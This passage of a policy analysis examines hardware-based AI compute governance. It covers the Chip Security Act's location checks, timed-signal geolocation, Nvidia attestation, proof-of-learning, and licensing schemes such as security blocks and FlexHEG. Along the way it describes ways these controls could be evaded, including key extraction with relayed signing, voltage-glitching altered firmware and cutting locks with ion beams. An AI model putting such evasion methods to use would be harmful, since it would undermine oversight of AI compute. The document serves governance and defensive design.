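| Assessment of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| Methods the assessment must cover | Preventing tampering, verifying workloads, altering smuggled chips | Preventing tampering |
| Further mechanisms | "Shall" follow within two years of the assessment | "May" follow within two years of the assessment |

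The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lists mechanisms including timed signals, periodic audits and attestations from a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of its chips. The Secretary could set different rules for different regions and companies. For example, Microsoft might only have to certify that it still controls the chips in its Malaysian data centre, while a little-known reseller's customers might have to answer timed signals. That would focus the effort where smugglers mostly work, but many exported chips might then never produce signed evidence.

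If Congress passes the June version in December 2026, the first requirement will be due in December 2027, and further mechanisms might not be required until about December 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calls these periods far too long and suspects that the chip industry pressed for them. The timing of one change is consistent with that suspicion. In July 2025, House drafters changed "180 days" to "one year" in the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), and trade associations wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee against the bill that same month.

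Rehman also objects to the word "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can bring chips back for the day, so visits need to be random or at very short notice. The Secretary could still require that in the rules. A change made after March is more worrying. The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, required the final rule to make companies report chips that failed their checks, but under the June amendment the rule only "may" do so. An exporter whose chips had all stopped responding might then not have to tell anyone.

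The committee approved its version 42–0 in March 2026, according to the bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act* on wtfvote.us. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the defence bill, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports. Negotiators released the combined text five days later.

As of 9 December, the Act was not yet law. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee that day and would then go to both chambers for final votes, which Bloomberg expected within days. The bill's prospects are good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The negotiators may have changed some of the June wording, though.

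### The kill-switch clause

Nvidia has said that its chips should not have kill switches, meaning ways to disable them remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety's reply to the bill's critics, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

The June text does less than that. Under it, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The Act would therefore neither require nor ban a kill switch. A company could add one voluntarily, and a separate clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law.

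Another clause says the same about location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, so the first stage would probably rely on software and firmware. This is discouraging for anyone hoping the Act will lead to hardware enforcement. Almost nothing of Foster's second goal remains in the bill, and restoring it would probably take another law.

### How a timed signal works

The check needs a trusted "landmark" server in a known place.

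1. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in private key and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature. If it is valid, that chip's key signed this challenge, and nobody prepared the answer in advance.
4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and works out how far away the chip could be.

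greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. Belfield's paper describes the relevant differences as microseconds, but the differences between countries are in milliseconds, since a microsecond of round-trip time corresponds to only about 100 metres.

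Suppose a company exports a chip to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark server is in nearby Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds through fibre. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. A smuggler could use radio links, which carry signals about 50% faster than fibre, but the reply would still take almost 13 milliseconds.

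Indirect cable routes, busy routers and the time the chip needs to sign all delay the reply, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not closer. Relaying the challenge from Johor to a smuggled chip in Shenzhen would only add to the delay.

But a slow reply proves little. If the Johor chip takes 30 milliseconds to reply, it could be in China or on a congested connection in Malaysia. The authority would have to repeat the test, perhaps from several servers, and then investigate. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS, the US export control agency, "has no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Timed signals would still improve on that by letting BIS set aside the chips that are very probably where they should be.

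Precision depends on having a server nearby. Fist expects the method to identify a chip's country, while the Center for AI Safety puts its precision at about 50 miles, which corresponds to a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out. A reply from a chip in Johor, which is much farther from China, could take several times as long and still pass.

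Satellite positioning would be more precise, but it is easy to fake and its signals do not get through data centre walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A timed signal is harder to fake as long as the key stays in the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key. A smuggler could then leave a small computer in Malaysia to sign the replies while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by a fingerprint of the hardware instead of a stored key. Their method correctly identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

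### Timed signals compared with inspections

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the options in a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Feldgoise described the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, published in October. The team looked at five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends chips to an inspector
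- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, whether by satellite, by timed signals or by the networks a chip connects to

The study required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

That counts against the scheme in which BIS would ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to an embassy. Avellar and Grunewald, who proposed it, use a more forgiving standard, under which a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler can beat it. They include video inspections for this reason, though they accept that an owner could stage one or fake the video feed with AI. The CSET team proposes that BIS start by accepting any method that meets all four criteria. The June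 amendment is looser because it would let a trusted company vouch for its own chips.

Feldgoise and colleagues then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what the two qualifying methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections did not find more chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario. This is not very surprising, since an inspector has to travel to each site, while a server can query thousands of chips remotely. The result seems robust to the assumptions the team varied, but the simulations cannot account for a weakness left out of the model, such as a cheap new way to copy keys.

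Feldgoise nevertheless said that timed signals have "serious limitations". The signals produce leads that someone has to follow up, and the study recommends physical inspections for that. Smugglers would also have to spend money to get around the signals, but Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how many this would deter.

Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip in a crate has no power, so it cannot respond. According to Transformer, smugglers typically divert chips at this stage by sending them through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia and relabelling them. If a registry showed that 1,000 chips should have started responding from Johor by March and none had, investigators could ask the buyer about them in April instead of discovering the loss years later.

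### What the checks would cost

The first cost estimates were very low. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

IAPS later estimated that worldwide coverage would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, Transformer reported in 2025. This is well above the 2024 figure but small compared with the trade it would protect, since $12.5 million buys only about 400 H100s.

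Researchers have also demonstrated the method on H100s using Google's ordinary cloud servers, so dedicated servers may not be necessary. In CSET's simulations, spending the money on this method found more smuggled chips than spending it on inspections. The larger expense may well be the staff who investigate chips that do not respond.

### How many chips reach China

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025 combined, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The Center for AI Safety puts the number for 2024 alone at 140,000, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but has since told the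 Senate that some chips ended up in China.

Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and their combined volume sets a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Estimating the total requires guessing how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether the hidden share is 50% or 90%. If the known schemes moved 50,000 chips, for example, the total would be 100,000 with a hidden share of 50% and 500,000 with a hidden share of 90%. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models to narrow the range, but they face the same problem. The estimate of 450,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

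The problem would be unimportant only if the estimate of 450,000 chips were far too high. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and worked together at 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^27 FLOP, which is Aguirre's cap, in about two months. The chips are of mixed types and probably scattered across many sites, but a tenth of them in one place could still pass 10^26 FLOP in about the same time.

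The Act would do little about the chips already in China. Its first requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, and these chips have already been moved. Their owners are unlikely to install a tracking update voluntarily. But the checks would give researchers much better data on later exports, because they could count the chips that had stopped responding.

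### Whether it would work at scale

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that chip tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres.

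Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, and that owners could send location signals through proxy servers or turn them off. Proxies can defeat methods that rely on a chip's internet address, but not a timed signal, because a proxy cannot make a reply arrive sooner. Turning the signal off is easy, but an authority that is paying attention would want to know why the chip had gone silent.

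False alarms are a more serious problem. If exporters had a million chips abroad and 0.1% failed the check each month because of network faults or repairs, BIS would get 1,000 false alarms a month. It could not investigate that many with a handful of officers in Asia. The June amendment would give companies a reasonable time to fix a failed check before reporting it, which should prevent many false alarms. The demonstrations on H100s cannot show how many would remain, so it would make sense to start with the countries where most smuggling happens.

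Some data centres have no outside network connection, for security reasons, so their chips could not respond to a signal. Trade associations argued that companies therefore could not comply. The Center for AI Safety replies that such sites could use audits or attestations instead. That would let companies comply, but a smuggler could also claim to run an isolated site, so inspectors would be most useful at these sites.

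### Security and foreign customers

Hoefer also worries that tracking software would give attackers a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that, because companies would sell the same chips in the United States, an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could learn where sensitive American systems are, or perhaps disable their chips. The Center was particularly concerned that the Senate bill told officials to study ways of modifying smuggled chips.

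The June amendment drops the requirement for that study. It also exempts chips in the United States and does not direct the Secretary to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. Supporters add that a timed signal can use the secure channels that data centre operators already use to monitor their chips, and that it does not reveal the data or models on the chips.

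These are good answers to the fear of a deliberate back door, but weaker ones to the risk of accidental flaws. Any new software can have bugs, and a company might install the same firmware on every chip it makes, including the exempt American ones. The risk seems acceptable if the software can report a location but cannot change how the chip works.

Foreign customers may distrust tracked chips. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace (2025) that a tracking requirement could backfire if the aim is to preserve America's lead in AI. Buyers might turn to Huawei, though not yet in large numbers, because Huawei's chip output provides far less computing power than Nvidia's. Supporters argue that tracking would help exports, because the United States could allow freer sales to a country such as Malaysia if it could check that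 the chips stayed there. The June amendment directs the Secretary to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms where appropriate, and allows a waiver if the requirements put American companies at too great a disadvantage.

All of this assumes that the US government still wants to keep chips from China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expressed doubt in Transformer that this would last much longer. But Congress now seems to be moving the other way. Faisal reports that the same defence bill would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.

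### What a chip's location leaves out

Location checks do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad. It could train a model over the internet on chips in Johor, and every chip would pass its check. Hoefer similarly points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Hoefer would rather have the government vet buyers and monitor cloud companies.

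Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of its work as three separate things to verify. They suggest checking company ownership records to verify the user and comparing the declared purpose with the customer's actual business. These checks would complement timed signals. Hoefer's preferred tools are no reason to forgo a cheap way of finding stolen hardware. But the checks also depend mostly on documents, which a careful intermediary can prepare.

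For oversight of training, a location check would at most show how many chips were in an area, which sets an upper limit on how much computing could be done there. Like a chip-hour total, it would not show what the chips were used for. With a precision of 50 miles, it also could not show whether the chips were in one data centre or several.

The same data could help inspectors under an international agreement such as the one MIRI drafted, since they would first have to find the chips. Rehman therefore wants the Act to require a record of every exported chip's location and user, which the June amendment only permits. Even a compulsory record would have a large gap, because the Act does not cover chips in the United States, where most of the leading American developers train their models.

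## What Nvidia's chips can attest about a training run

For a location check, a chip only has to sign a random number. Nvidia's recent AI chips can also sign a description of the firmware they are running, which an outsider can check remotely. This is remote attestation, which Nvidia already sells as part of its confidential computing feature.

Nvidia built confidential computing for customers who want to protect their data, not for regulators. A hospital that rents chips from a cloud company, for example, may not want the company's staff to see its patient records. Confidential computing keeps the records encrypted wherever the staff could reach them, and attestation lets the hospital confirm that the protection is working before it sends any data. A regulator would use the same technology to check on the customer or the chips' owner. Much of it is useful for that, but some of it makes those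 checks harder.

### From the factory key to the outside check

The protection starts on the server's ordinary processor. Intel and AMD make processors that can run a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment for a whole simulated computer. With the H100, Nvidia extended this protection to the AI chip. Nvidia has published few details of how the H100 does this and keeps most of the code closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to work it out, partly by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip.

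1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into fuses on the chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. Nvidia also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
2. At start-up, the chip loads only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature. The hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next restart, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.
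3. The chip mixes its secret with fingerprints of the firmware to make a second key, and uses the factory key to vouch for it.
4. With the second key, the chip signs an attestation report. The report contains 64 measurements, each a fingerprint of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
5. The verifier traces the certificates back to Nvidia, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's list of approved values. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

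If everything matches, the customer can let the chip start work.

### What the signed report leaves out

A valid attestation report proves that a genuine Nvidia chip started up with approved firmware and settings. The firmware cannot change until the chip restarts, so this remains true while the chip runs. The processor provides a companion report on the virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that this second report measures the software loaded at launch.

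Neither report records what the chip does next. A chip that spent 100 days on the hypothetical run of 3.5×10^26 FLOP could produce the same attestation report as a chip that sat idle. An authority enforcing a compute threshold needs to know how much computing took place, which training run it was for and which chips were linked together. The attestation report does not record the amount of computing or identify the training run, and how much it shows about links depends on the chip's generation.

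Software could fill part of the gap. An authority could approve a training program that counts its own steps and signs the total. The program's fingerprint would appear in the processor's report, so the developer could not secretly replace it with a version that undercounts. But developers change their training code constantly, sometimes in the middle of a run, and the authority would have to approve every version. A small metering program running underneath the developer's code would be more practical, if it had something trustworthy to count.

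### Performance counters

The H100's performance counters, which are meant for debugging, are the obvious way to measure a training run's computation. According to Ansari, they track floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and the data passing between chips. But engineers can start and stop them at will, and a meter that produced evidence would have to run whenever the chip did, count only upwards, keep its total through a power cut and sign its readings. Adapting the existing counters is the cheapest and weakest of the three on-chip metering designs Ansari compares. Ansari would use it for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate.

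Nvidia's full confidential mode best protects the chip's work from interference. But according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia disables the usual performance counters in this mode, because someone could use the readings to infer what the chip is doing. A separate mode for developers leaves the counters on, though Nvidia intends it for tuning software.

Confidential mode also limits the server's management tools to basic information about the chip's health. A cloud company might then lose some of the readings it would need to classify its customers' workloads. A regulator that required confidential computing everywhere could therefore end up with less evidence in some respects than it had before.

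Nvidia could probably avoid this problem by having the firmware read the counters privately and sign one total a day, which would reveal very little about the customer's work. This would require at least new firmware, and perhaps new hardware if the total had to resist tampering by a determined owner.

### Counting the same work twice

If every chip reports only its own operations, an authority can add up the totals. But under Aguirre's plan, every model output would eventually carry a signed statement of all the compute that went into it. A chip that receives a result from another chip would then have to add the sender's total to its own, and chips exchange results at every step of training.

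Suppose two chips each do one unit of work per step, then swap results, and each adds the other's total to its own. After one step each chip's total is 2, which is correct. In the next step each chip adds a unit to reach 3, and the swap raises its total to 6, although the two chips have done only 4 units between them. After ten steps each chip's total is 2,046, although the two have done only 20 units of work.

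To avoid double counting, the chips would need to record which chip did which piece of work, so that each could detect work it had already counted. The design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* has a second processor, with no equivalent in the H100, that monitors all transfers to and from the chip, and Ansari says this prevents double counting.

Repeated work is more of a legal problem, because a law based on signed readings would need to specify whether that work counts. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, which can add about a third to the number of operations. For the model with 1.4 trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives 3.4×10^26 FLOP, but an accurate meter could read 4.5×10^26. A run that crashes also has to restart from its last saved copy and redo the lost hours. Aguirre's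 rule would presumably exclude the lost work because it did not affect the finished model, but a meter would include it.

### From one chip to a rack

The H100 was Nvidia's first AI chip with confidential computing. Nvidia offered early access to the feature in July 2023, and the general release in 2024 supported only one chip per virtual machine, which made it unusable for training a large model across thousands of chips. Nvidia has since removed much of this limit, which policy papers from around that time often treat as a reason to doubt attestation.

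| Hardware | Largest protected group | Links between chips in the group | Groups in a run on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, first release | 1 chip | None | 100,000 |
| H100 and H200, later mode | 8 chips | Not encrypted | 12,500 |
| B200 | 8 chips | Encrypted | 12,500 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 chips | Encrypted | 1,389 |

In the later mode for the H100 and H200, attestation also covers the four switches connecting the eight chips, as Nvidia explained when it released the mode. The B200 can run protected workloads on one chip or several, according to Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*.

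The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, and its chips are in "full production". In a technical description of the platform, Nvidia says the whole rack forms a single trusted execution environment. A customer can check that the chips, processors, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload match approved measurements. Including the workload is an advance, but the check identifies the software without showing how much computing it did.

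Racks from the previous generation, which are already in many of the largest data centres, presumably cannot offer the same guarantee. The AI chip's protection depends on a confidential virtual machine on the processor, and Nvidia's comparison lists no confidential computing for Grace, the processor in those racks.

Even with the newest hardware, the 100,000-chip run would span almost 1,400 racks. The network cards can encrypt the traffic between racks and attest to their own firmware. This protects the data but does not show an authority that it knows about every rack taking part.

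O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links could also reveal the layout of a cluster. If a chip could exchange data only with partners whose keys it held, a signed list of those keys would show which chips it could work with. In the earlier example, the developer hands over readings from 25,000 chips and leaves out the other 75,000. The lists from the 25,000 chips would include partners that had sent no readings, so the authority would know to ask for the missing readings.

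Nvidia is working on attestation for larger groups of chips. In the summary of a June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) mention a solution for several machines at once and "out-of-band" attestation, which normally means collecting the evidence through a server's management hardware. That might suit a regulator who did not want to rely on the customer's software. They still list as a challenge how to bind separate parts into one trusted system, so that nobody can swap a component or pass off a report from a different machine. A regulator who needs proof of which chips did the training faces much the same problem.

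### Checking a run from saved copies

An authority could also check the record of how the model changed during training. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used in between. A verifier picks some of the intervals and, for each one, loads the earlier copy, repeats the training on the same data and checks whether the result is close to the later copy.

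The rerun's result will rarely match the original exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The verifier has to allow some tolerance, and this is a weak point. Later researchers made false records that passed the check and took less compute to produce than real training.

Jia and colleagues also had a different purpose, which was to let a model's owner prove that they had trained it, for example after a theft. A developer under a compute limit may want to hide a run or make it look smaller, so a record written only by the developer is not enough.

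Yonadav Shavit addresses this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from DeepMind. In Shavit's scheme the chip makes part of the record itself:

1. From time to time, the chip's firmware takes a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory and stores a hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the parameters but changes if any of them changes.
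2. Inspectors later read the hashes from a random sample of chips.
3. For each hash, the developer has to produce a saved copy of the model that matches it, and the training record that led to that copy.
4. The inspectors replay randomly chosen segments of the record on a cluster that both sides trust, so that the model and data do not leak.

The developer cannot invent a history afterwards, because replaying it must reproduce the exact parameters that the chips recorded during the run. A history that passes this test shows which run the chips were working on and how many training steps they did, from which the inspectors can calculate the compute. Nvidia's attestation report lacks this information. The two methods would work well together, since attestation can prove that a chip is running the firmware that takes the snapshots, but Nvidia would first have to write and sign that firmware.

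But replaying segments takes a lot of compute. Suppose the developer of the 100-day run saves 1,000 copies, one every 2.4 hours. Replaying ten segments, or 1% of the run, would take inspectors 100 days on a cluster of 1,000 H100s. If the developer saved a copy every 14 minutes instead, replaying ten segments would take ten days. But the developer would have to store 10,000 copies of a 1.4-trillion-parameter model, about 28 petabytes for the parameters alone at 16 bits each.

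Training has also changed since 2023, when developers spent most of their compute on teaching models to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a model may run programs or search the web as it trains. An inspector cannot replay a visit to a web page that has since changed, so the developer would have to record everything the model received.

Nobody has shown that such a scheme works on a frontier training run. Ansari puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms in his survey. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both proof-of-learning and the verification of compute workloads as unsolved.

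### How many chips to inspect

The sampling is on firmer ground. Let f be the share of chips that hold evidence of a violation. A chip picked at random misses the evidence with probability 1 − f, and n chips all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. Therefore:

chance of finding evidence = 1 − (1 − f)^n

As in the audits of Belfield's registry, inspecting a random sample of 300 chips gives about a 95% chance of finding something that affects 1% of them, because the chance of missing it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The same sample is enough for a fleet of 100,000 or a million, since fleet size hardly matters when it is much larger than the sample. If only 0.1% of the chips hold evidence, inspectors need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance of finding it.

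A large violation is much easier to catch than that. An undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days would occupy about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. For a developer with 100,000 chips, f would be 29%, and checking nine random chips would give a 95% chance of catching the run. The developer could bring f down to 1% by using only 1,000 chips, but then the run would take almost eight years. Moving the work from chip to chip would make detection easier, because it would leave evidence on more chips.

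These figures assume that every chip in the run kept a snapshot. A chip that takes one snapshot a day at a random time has only about a 4% chance of recording any particular hour's work, so short jobs could go unrecorded. Shavit's calculation accounts for the number of snapshots per day. The sample also has to be drawn from all the developer's chips, including any it bought secretly, so Shavit's scheme includes monitoring the chip supply chain, which Belfield's registry would do.

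The formula gives less encouraging results for the replayed segments. Ten random segments have a 97% chance of including a false one if 30% of the training record is false, but only about a 10% chance if 1% is false. Checking ten segments would therefore probably expose a developer who invented much of the run, but miss one who hid a day of training on forbidden data.

### Physical access and rival states

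Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated protections of this kind. Nvidia designed confidential computing to withstand software attacks and basic physical ones, and Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. That limit is sensible for a commercial product, because a cloud company has little to gain from breaking into its customers' chips and would lose a lot of business if anyone found out.

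The same limit is probably acceptable for domestic regulation, at least at first. A company that tampered with its chips would risk prosecution, and some of its employees would have to know about it. The limit is a much bigger problem between rival states. Each government could have a well-equipped laboratory spend years trying to tamper with its own chips. If the laboratory succeeded, the other side might be unable to tell from the signatures. China would also have to accept evidence that depends on an American company's keys.

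Ansari argues that chips used to verify a treaty should be designed to show signs of tampering, as International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards do, because making them impossible to break into is unrealistic. Attestation on current chips could therefore reduce the number of inspections, but treaty inspectors would still need to visit data centres to look for those signs and choose for themselves which chips to open.

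## Chips that need a licence to run

An authority can use attestation and inspections to learn what a developer has done with its chips, but operating licences, which the chips would need in order to run, would let it prevent that work. The simplest version needs only new firmware. Stronger versions need thousands of small locks inside the chip, or a second processor that guards everything the chip sends and receives.

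In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a licensing scheme called offline licensing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) presents a design for the locks, called security blocks. The design with a second processor is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. *Part II* of a study for the British research agency ARIA (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out how engineers might build it.

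| | Offline licensing | Security blocks | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it meters | Clock cycles, arithmetic, data transfers or energy | Operations in the part of the chip that each block controls | Operations across a whole cluster, among other things |
| Who signs | One regulator or several | A regulator or a group of countries | An agreed number of governments or other parties |
| When permission runs out | The chip halts or falls to 1% of its performance | Essential circuits stop and the results are useless | The chip stops |
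| If someone tampers | The chip could discard its remaining allowance | The attacker may break the chip; detectors could cancel the allowance | The enclosure shows the damage or disables the chip |
| Existing chips | Possibly, through a firmware update | No | Possibly, with extra hardware |

### Offline licensing

To set the limit in a licence, the regulator has to choose what the chip will count. O'Gara and colleagues list RAND's options, which include arithmetic operations, memory transfers, traffic between chips and energy.

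*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) measures a licence in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work, because every AI chip can already count them. Its example licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 at its rated speed completes about 1.8 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last just over six days.

But the clock runs at much the same rate whether the chip is multiplying or waiting for data, so a licence for a set number of cycles in effect limits how long the chip can run. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 4×10^14 FLOP/s, or about 10^21 operations a month. The same number of cycles would allow up to 2.6×10^21 operations if the owner could keep the chip at full utilisation. A regulator that wanted to cap operations would have to meter them directly or plan for the higher figure.

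The chip would handle a licence as follows:

1. When it starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks in its memory for a new licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, carries the regulator's signature and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before.
3. It permanently records the serial number, so that the owner cannot reuse the licence, and adds the allowance to its meter.
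4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

A chip without a licence does no computing at all in Petrie's version, but in RAND's, according to Ansari, it still runs at 1% of its normal performance. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would match 1,000 normal ones, which could complete Magic's training run of 1.5×10^23 FLOP in under five days at 40% utilisation. If small runs can now produce capable models, a regulator would want unlicensed chips to stop completely.

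Keeping a permanent record of used licences is difficult on existing chips, which Petrie guesses may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. If each licence used one bit, monthly licences would need 60 bits over five years, but daily licences would need more than 1,800. A regulator might therefore have to use monthly licences and wait up to a month for chips to stop. Alternatively, the chip could produce a random number at each start-up for the regulator to sign. This would remove the need for the record but make every restart depend on the regulator.

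Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that each chip prove it has used its previous licence before it gets another.

Petrie does not want chip makers to decide who gets a licence, since they might not want the bad publicity of refusing customers. But the regulator's public key is in the firmware, and the chip accepts any sufficiently recent firmware that its maker has signed. The maker could therefore replace the regulator's key or remove the licence check, and so could anyone who stole the maker's signing key. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence would not prevent this.

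An attacker with physical access might not need a key. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual method: the attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment it checks the signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept the firmware. The attack could be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Owners of chips already sold would have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips.

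### Thousands of locks on one chip

Firmware licensing has a few central checks, and an attacker needs to bypass only one of them. Petrie's later design spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip, each with its own licence check. Every block also does a small but essential part of the chip's normal work, such as sending data left or right at a junction.

A block has no allowance when the power comes on. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority. The authority signs the number, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance. Each operation the block permits uses one unit, and when none are left, the block stops doing its share of the work. A smuggler can't keep the chip running by cutting it off from the outside world, because it stops on its own unless the authority regularly renews its allowance.

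The authority's public key is built into the chip's circuit, but its private key is never on the chip, so someone who opened the chip would find no secret to steal.

The blocks take up very little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, or some 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for a whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add:

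10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

Petrie expects layout to be a bigger problem than area, because the blocks could complicate the chip's physical design. A faulty block could also stop legitimate work.

An attacker could try to cut the blocks out of the circuit with a focused ion beam, a tool for editing chips. The features of leading AI chips are too small for most of these tools, and Petrie would place the security circuits right beside the ones they control, so that a slip could ruin the chip. If an attacker could safely disable each block 99.9% of the time, the chance of safely disabling all 10,000 would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The attacker might not need to disable every block if they could avoid using the circuits that some blocks control, so a designer would have to make sure that every useful path through the chip passed through several blocks.

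This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. A flaw in their common design, or a stolen licensing key, could unlock them all at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block, including one that needs no cryptography. That block shares a 10,000-bit secret with the authority, and each licence must contain 50 of those bits, which the block picks at random. After 100 licences, the owner would have seen at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. Trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) possibilities at one guess a second would take about a year.

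In Petrie's example, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and every block's licence is renewed twice a day. The licensing authority would have to issue 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can sign that many, but officials couldn't review each one, so they would set the policy and software would make the individual decisions. Anyone who took over that software could then license any chip. Separate keys for each batch of chips would limit the damage. The authority would also need to keep backup copies of its keys in several places, because the chips would stop permanently if every copy were lost.

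Petrie designed the blocks mainly to defeat a secret project that has $1 billion and expert staff and wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A government with its own chip laboratories would be harder to defeat. Ansari points out that the blocks are spread across the chip's surface and exposed, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

A security block checks only whether the chip has permission to run. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would also examine what the AI chip was doing and apply more detailed rules. An early *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two conditions for such a system: nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

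In the strongest version, all the AI chip's data passes through the guarantee processor, which can measure how much computing the chip does, encrypt its messages and control which other chips can read them. It could also repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations to check that the developer had described them correctly. It would then sign a certificate that the job followed the rules, without revealing the model.

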